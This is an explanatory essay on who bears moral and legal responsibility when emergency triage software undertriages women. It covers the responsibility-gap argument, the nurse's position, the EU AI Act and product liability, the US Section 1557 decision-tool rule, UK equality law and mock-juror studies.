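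Another limit of the study is the wording of its explanation. "Because the patient is a woman" gives no medical argument, and few developers would let a product display it. Lima and colleagues chose blunt wording so that everyone would recognise the discrimination. A more realistic message might be that women with these symptoms are less likely than men to be having a heart attack, which is close to the defence Babylon offered. Participants might have thought that fairer, especially if the message included both risks. It might also have persuaded them when it was wrong, because a 5% risk sounds low to anyone who does not know that the cutoff for urgent care is about 2%.

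The software in the Taylor story also made the decision alone, whereas real hospital tools usually advise a nurse. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a 2026 study of one such triage tool, notes that nurses kept final authority over each decision and that the risks they perceive may include personal liability and unequal performance across groups of patients. Lima and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which people held the user more responsible when the car was only partly autonomous. By analogy, the public might shift some of the blame for Taylor's wait from the developer to a nurse who accepted the software's suggestion, even if the screen had shown the nurse no reason to doubt it.

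Blame is only one kind of judgement about responsibility, and it does not settle who is legally responsible for the decision. Lima and colleagues also asked about obligation, meaning how responsible each party was for ensuring the decision was correct. In the Taylor experiment, participants gave the hospital an average of 4.71 out of 6, the developer 4.40 and the AI system 3.26. Neither the stated reason nor Taylor's death changed these averages significantly. A developer whose software hides its reason may get less blame when something goes wrong, but people still expect the developer, and the hospital even more, to have made sure the decision was right.

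## Who is responsible when a triage system discriminates

Suppose a 55-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pressure and nausea. The hospital's software suggests level 3, and the triage nurse, who has a full waiting room, accepts the suggestion. Two hours later an ECG shows a heart attack, and part of the heart muscle has died. When an auditor enters the same case as a man's, the software suggests the more urgent level 2. The developer had trained the software on records that omitted many women's heart attacks, and neither the developer nor the hospital had run this swap test.

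### Five kinds of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible may be asking who caused the delay, who is at fault for it (blame), who had a duty beforehand to get the decision right (obligation), who must answer for it and face consequences (accountability), or whom the law can make pay (liability).

| | Cause | Blame | Obligation | Accountability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the software on flawed records | Yes, if reasonable testing would have found the bias | Test the software and disclose its limits | To regulators and customers | Possible, for a defective product |
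| Hospital | Bought the software and left her waiting | Yes, if it made no checks | Check the software and staff the department | To patients and inspectors | Possible, for negligence or discrimination |
| Nurse | Accepted level 3 | Depends on what the nurse could see | Apply the triage scale to this patient | To the employer and professional body | Possible, though an employer often pays |
| Regulator | Allowed the product on the market | Yes, if it ignored clear warnings | Set and enforce the rules | To parliament and the courts | Rare |
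| Software | Produced the suggestion | Disputed | None | None | None |

Someone can cause harm without deserving blame. Doctors who failed to diagnose women's heart attacks years earlier contributed to this woman's delay through the records they left, but they could not have foreseen how those records would be used. Someone can also be liable without being at fault. For example, a developer may have to compensate a patient for a defect that careful testing would have missed. The hospital would have neglected its duty to check the software just as badly if the woman had only had indigestion, but probably nobody would have noticed.

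The software directly caused the low rating, but it cannot understand a duty, meaningfully explain itself to an inquiry or pay damages. The European Parliament suggested a legal status for advanced robots in 2017, but no EU law has adopted it.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Applied to this case, the argument runs as follows:

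1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could know enough about how it would happen and could control it.
2. The developer of a learning system does not write its rules. The system derives them from data, and may keep changing after release.
3. So neither the developer nor the hospital could predict or control the level that the software gave this woman.
4. So neither of them is responsible for it.
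5. The software is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible either.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would fail.

The second premise is only partly true of triage software. Many models stop learning before hospitals use them, so a hospital can test the same system it will use on patients. A language model that a company runs on its own servers is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because the company can change it without the hospital knowing. But the company makes those changes, so someone is still in control.

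The argument's third step is its weakest, because predicting one patient's triage level is much harder than foreseeing a kind of error. A restaurant that never cleans its kitchen cannot predict which customer will fall ill, but it is still to blame when one does. By 2026, the risk that software would undertriage women with heart attacks was equally foreseeable. Babylon's case had been public for seven years, and the clinical evidence on missed diagnoses was much older.

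Testing would also have been easy, because it takes only 400 short queries, or 200 pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's gender. If the software was as biased on chest pain as DeepSeek was in Young and Matthews's audit, the woman would be expected to fare worse in about 16 pairs and the man in about 2. Unbiased software would produce a split that uneven in less than one in 700 audits. A developer who sold the software without running this test cannot say the bias was unforeseeable.

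This reply does not cover every case. In Wong's headache experiment, the models sent young men to the emergency room more often than young women, a pattern few developers would have thought to look for. If a developer tests the software thoroughly and still misses a bias like this, nobody has been negligent, and Matthias's conclusion remains plausible for that case.

Another reply is that responsibility is spread among many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. In triage, clinicians wrote the flawed records, engineers chose to train on them, a manager signed the contract and a nurse clicked "accept". The same problem could arise with a fixed question tree, so machine learning is not what makes blame hard to assign.

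Matthias could answer that if responsibility is spread among people whose parts were each small and reasonable, no one may end up responsible. That is a good reason to assess the organisations as well as the individuals. The company that developed the system had the training data and the means to test it, even if no engineer was told to do so.

Organisations can also take on responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed that a person of sufficiently high rank should agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A hospital could similarly name a clinical director who accepts responsibility for the software's triage levels and has the power to switch the software off. Strict product liability also assigns financial responsibility in advance, because the developer pays for injuries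 caused by defects whether or not it was careless.

Accepting responsibility in advance settles who must answer for harm and who must pay for it, but it does not make that person guilty. In 2016 John Danaher called the remaining problem a "retribution gap", in which victims may want someone punished when no one did wrong. In the woman's case someone probably did, because the developer and the hospital both skipped an easy test. The gap is a real problem for harm that remains after good testing, which is a much smaller share of the harm than the original argument implies.

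### The nurse closest to the patient

Besides the worry that nobody will take the blame, known as the responsibility gap, there is a worry that the wrong person will. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a nurse could similarly absorb the blame for a triage system, protecting the reputation of the software and the company that sold it. Lawton and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*.

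The nurse in this example could not have detected the bias, because it shows up only in comparisons between patients and a nurse sees one patient at a time. The nurse may also have had only two or three minutes and no explanation beyond "level 3". A hospital that bought the software to save time cannot reasonably expect staff to redo its work for every patient.

However, the nurse could have caught the mistake. Chest pressure like hers belongs at level 2, so a nurse who asked the standard questions had grounds to overrule the software. A nurse who accepted level 3 for a patient with only nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw would deserve much less blame, because nothing obvious would have contradicted the software's suggestion. Hospitals also most need help from software with patients like these.

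The Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British family doctors, told a government commission that accountability for patient care should remain with the clinician (RCGP, 2026). It also argued that doctors must not come under pressure to follow AI recommendations, and that developers, vendors and healthcare organisations must share responsibility for harm if they deploy a system without adequate validation and monitoring. These positions are compatible if clinicians are responsible for individual decisions and the organisations are responsible for patterns across patients. In practice, an inquiry that begins with one injured patient will examine the clinician's decision before it examines any wider pattern.

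The RCGP suggests some protections, including an audit trail that shows what the software recommended and what the clinician did. This record would help a nurse show that a suggestion was wrong. It could also be used as evidence against a nurse who accepted hundreds of suggestions a week with no time to review them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, confirms that software for prioritising emergency department patients is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment.

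These duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

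Many triage tools will fall into both groups. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack is likely to count as a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Commission's May 2026 draft, explains that such a tool would have to meet both the device rules and the AI Act. The draft guidelines are not binding.

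Once the duties apply, the developer will have to do most of the testing for bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and keep technical documents showing that the system complies. The act does not require a swap test or a comparison of miss rates. A developer could check that its records contain equal numbers of men and women and still miss the heart attacks that doctors never diagnosed in women, although the duty to consider what the data are supposed to measure should prompt someone to ask about missed diagnoses.

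Hospitals will have lighter duties. They must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and, if they provide public services, assess its risks to particular groups before using it. The Omnibus allows a hospital to process sensitive data, such as health records, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary, but does not require it to. The hospital in the example could lawfully have skipped the swap test even if the full act had been in force, provided it had met its other duties.

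If a developer puts a system on the market before the start date, the high-risk rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a public hospital counts as a public authority, it could still be using an untested triage program on patients in the summer of 2030.

The rules may also change again before they apply. The Commission can exempt products from parts of the AI Act where device law gives equal protection. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a separate proposal that would regulate AI in medical devices mainly under device law. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned against that in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026). Its members have a commercial interest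 in testing requirements, but the proposal also matters for patients, because the bias duties would then depend on the device rules.

A question tree that clinicians write entirely by hand probably falls outside the AI Act, since the act does not treat software that only follows human-written rules as AI. Such a tree can still discriminate, for example by asking about chest pain but not jaw pain, but the act would not require its developer to check for this.

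### Could a patient in the EU find out?

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives a right to an explanation to people who believe that a decision based on a listed high-risk system harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

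The woman in the example could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, but probably not until December 2027. Although the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, the rules that define which systems are high-risk start only then. Even after that, the hospital might truthfully reply that the software had weighed her symptoms, age and sex, without telling her that a man would have got level 2. Someone who used a symptom checker at home might have no right to an explanation, because no hospital had made a decision about them.

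European data protection law may already entitle a triage patient to an explanation of how software assessed her. It gives people a right to information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision if the organisation receiving it draws strongly on it. Triage software might therefore fall under this rule if a nurse nearly always accepted the level it assigned. In a 2025 case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract, the court indicated that a company could meet its duty by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. For a female triage patient, that could mean learning what level the software would have assigned if her record had said "male".

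AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may add little in practice to this older right. Article 86 would be most useful where a nurse made a real decision with the software's help, since the older right might not apply there.

The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) describes an explanation as often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. National bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also investigate. Under the Omnibus, they can obtain a developer's documents through the authority that supervises AI products, if they need them for their work. An equality body could then compare many patients, which isn't possible with one patient's explanation.

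### Paying for the harm in the EU

The AI Act provides for fines, which go to the state, but has no compensation scheme for patients. Compensation comes mainly from product liability and discrimination law.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. Whether software counted as one was disputed under the 1985 directive, which still covers older products. A patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the developer was careless. A hospital that builds software for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

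Patients will rarely have the evidence to prove a defect, so the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be true. A swap test in which the man got level 2 would be strong initial evidence.

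Developers can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence. The defence would be hard to use for sex bias in chest pain triage, which a few hundred queries can reveal. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, so a developer cannot easily use Matthias's argument that the machine taught itself.

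The patient still has to show that the delay made a difference, which may be the hardest part. On Rao and colleagues' figures, a half-hour delay would raise a 10% risk of death within a year to 10.75%. Of 1,075 deaths among 10,000 women delayed, about 75, or 7%, would be due to the delay. In a court that asks whether the delay more likely than not caused the death, none of the 1,075 families would succeed on these figures alone, because the delay would have to at least double the risk. Software can therefore cause many deaths without anyone being able to prove that it caused a particular one.

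A patient cannot claim for discrimination alone under the EU product liability directive, which requires injury or another listed kind of damage. Under the 2004 directive on goods and services, a patient can claim without physical injury. If the patient then establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the hospital has to prove that there was none.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue users of AI systems for negligence. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a negligence claim against the hospital in the example would depend on national law.

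### The American rule on decision tools

In the United States, the main duty falls on the hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits sex discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule that implements it (Federal Register, 2024) has a provision on "patient care decision support tools". According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the provision covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software.

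The provision bars hospitals from discriminating through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts both to identify the tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

Because the rule focuses on inputs, it misses some of the tools that most need checking. The GRACE score underestimated women's risk without using their sex, so a hospital would not have had to identify it because of sex, though the score does use age. The rule would also miss a blinded triage program that gave too little weight to sweating in women, if the program used none of the listed characteristics. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that program, but no one would have a specific duty to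 look for the problem. The rule requires no particular test and does not cover developers that receive no federal health money.

Section 92.210, the provision on decision tools, is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) notice of the judgment does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions. HHS, the US health department, announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against sex discrimination that the court had left in place. A transgender patient whom software disadvantaged because of gender identity could not rely on the parts the court struck down.

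It is less certain how vigorously HHS will enforce the provision. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that the department's priorities had changed, several online compliance resources had disappeared and a large reorganisation was under way. An executive order in April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination, which includes much of the bias in triage software.

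A patient can complain to HHS or go to court. Section 1557 is enforced under rules from older civil rights laws, which generally require people seeking damages to prove intentional discrimination. A patient who showed that the software gave a man a higher triage level could argue that it had treated her differently because of sex, but the hospital would reply that it had not known. In 2022, the Supreme Court also ruled out damages for emotional distress in such cases, so a woman who waited longer but regained her health might win nothing. The rule gives patients no right to an explanation, so they would probably need an investigation or the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit to learn that the software had taken sex into account.

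### Equality law and the MHRA in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Its Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect sex discrimination by service providers, including hospitals and the companies behind symptom checkers. A claim of direct discrimination requires that the circumstances of the two people compared are not materially different. A hospital could use the base-rate defence against such a claim, but the defence is weak if both patients are well above the cutoff for urgent care.

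Public hospitals also have an "equality duty", which requires them to consider how their decisions affect people of each sex. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in 2020, after Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over facial recognition. The court held that the force had not done enough to check the software for race or sex bias, and could not simply rely on the manufacturer, which had kept its training data secret. An NHS hospital that bought triage software without checking it for sex bias would probably breach the duty for the same reason. The duty comes closer than the AI Act to requiring hospitals to test the software themselves.

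A patient who sues must first prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and then the hospital must show that it did not discriminate. Courts can award compensation for injured feelings, so the patient does not have to prove that the delay damaged the heart. But a patient normally has six months to start a claim, and a person who does not know that the software treats women differently has no reason to start one. A freedom of information request to a public hospital might reveal whether it had tested the software. The duty to explain fully automated decisions may also help, though not if a nurse was meaningfully involved.

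A patient may also be able to sue for negligence. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital trust was responsible for the misleading information, even though the receptionist was not a clinician. A court might reason similarly about misleading information from software. In England, the NHS trust normally pays the damages for its staff's negligence, though a nurse's career may still suffer.

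The MHRA, whose officials had shared Watkins's concerns about Babylon, set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in 2025 and that winter asked for evidence. Its questions included who should be liable when a clinician wrongly overrides a correct AI answer, and when a clinician follows a wrong one.

The RCGP wants a complete overhaul because it considers current liability law unfit for AI and oversight fragmented, with the MHRA and the Care Quality Commission still sharing responsibility as they did in Babylon's time. It wants developers to be primarily responsible for safe design and to monitor their products for bias in use, and it wants buyers to challenge developers' claims. It also supports treating AI tools in general practice as at least class II devices by default, which would end the self-declared low-risk status that Babylon's chatbot had.

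RCGP argues that a clinician who can justify overriding the software should not automatically be liable if the software later turns out to have been right. It also argues that where organisations manage safety together, liability should go to those best able to reduce the risk, which in the example would be the developer and the hospital. RCGP is a professional body arguing for limits on its own members' liability, but this principle also gives the parties who can run a swap test a reason to do so.

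A safety regulator also needs to hear about failures. RCGP says very few people have reported problems with AI tools through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, despite anecdotal concerns. Sex bias is especially unlikely to be reported this way, because each report would describe one delayed diagnosis and would not show that a man would have fared better.

### Cases, enforcement and mock jurors

No court appears to have decided, as of December 2026, whether triage software discriminated by sex. The closest official actions were about other problems. In 2022, California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in their decision tools. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, over claims that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. Neither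 action established what a hospital owes to a patient whom software ranks too low.

Many symptom checkers carry a disclaimer that they do not provide a diagnosis, as Babylon's did. Zawati and Lang point out that a court might disregard this and treat an app that links symptoms to diseases as diagnosing, and that it remains unclear who is responsible when an app makes an error.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) used about 2,000 American adults as mock jurors to test how liability might fall on clinicians. Participants read about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice, and whose patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in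 the same way.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had spotted the abnormality than if AI had also missed it. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

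By analogy, jurors might treat the triage nurse leniently because the software made the same mistake. But assigning level 3 to suspicious chest pressure departs from standard triage, so following the software may not protect the nurse as well as following standard advice protected the doctors. A nurse who raised the woman to level 2 against the software's advice would face little legal risk if the woman was ill. If the woman was not ill, and another patient suffered while waiting behind her, the software's advice could become evidence against the nurse. These are guesses, because both studies were about doctors, neither involved discrimination, and participants read a summary individually instead of hearing the evidence and deliberating as a jury.

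### Where the law and public blame agree and part

The public and the law both expect the hospital and the developer to get the decision right. British and American discrimination law put the main duty on the hospital, while the EU AI Act will make the developer responsible for most of the testing. Participants in Lima and colleagues' Taylor experiment also put the main duty on the hospital.

Participants gave the software some of the blame, but no legal system covered here can hold it liable. This difference would matter more if blaming the software let the people behind it escape responsibility, but Lima and colleagues found no sign of that.

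They also differ over who should be held responsible for discrimination in particular. When the software's output listed Taylor's sex as the reason, blame rose mainly for the developer. In the United States, a patient cannot bring a Section 1557 claim against a developer that receives no federal health money, and the EU's product liability rules allow a claim against the developer only if the patient suffered injury or other listed harm. A woman who waited two extra hours and recovered would have to seek redress from the hospital instead.

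Blame and legal liability can both depend on whether the patient happens to be harmed. Participants blamed the hospital more when Taylor died, and product liability and negligence law compensate only for harm. Under discrimination law in the EU and the UK, however, a patient can in principle claim for the unequal treatment itself.

Public blame and legal liability differ most when a developer stays silent. Silence spares the developer of a biased system some public blame, but under the EU's new product liability rules, a court presumes that a product was defective if its developer refuses to disclose evidence. However, a patient has to suspect a problem before going to court, and software that gives no reason for its decisions gives the patient little cause to suspect one.
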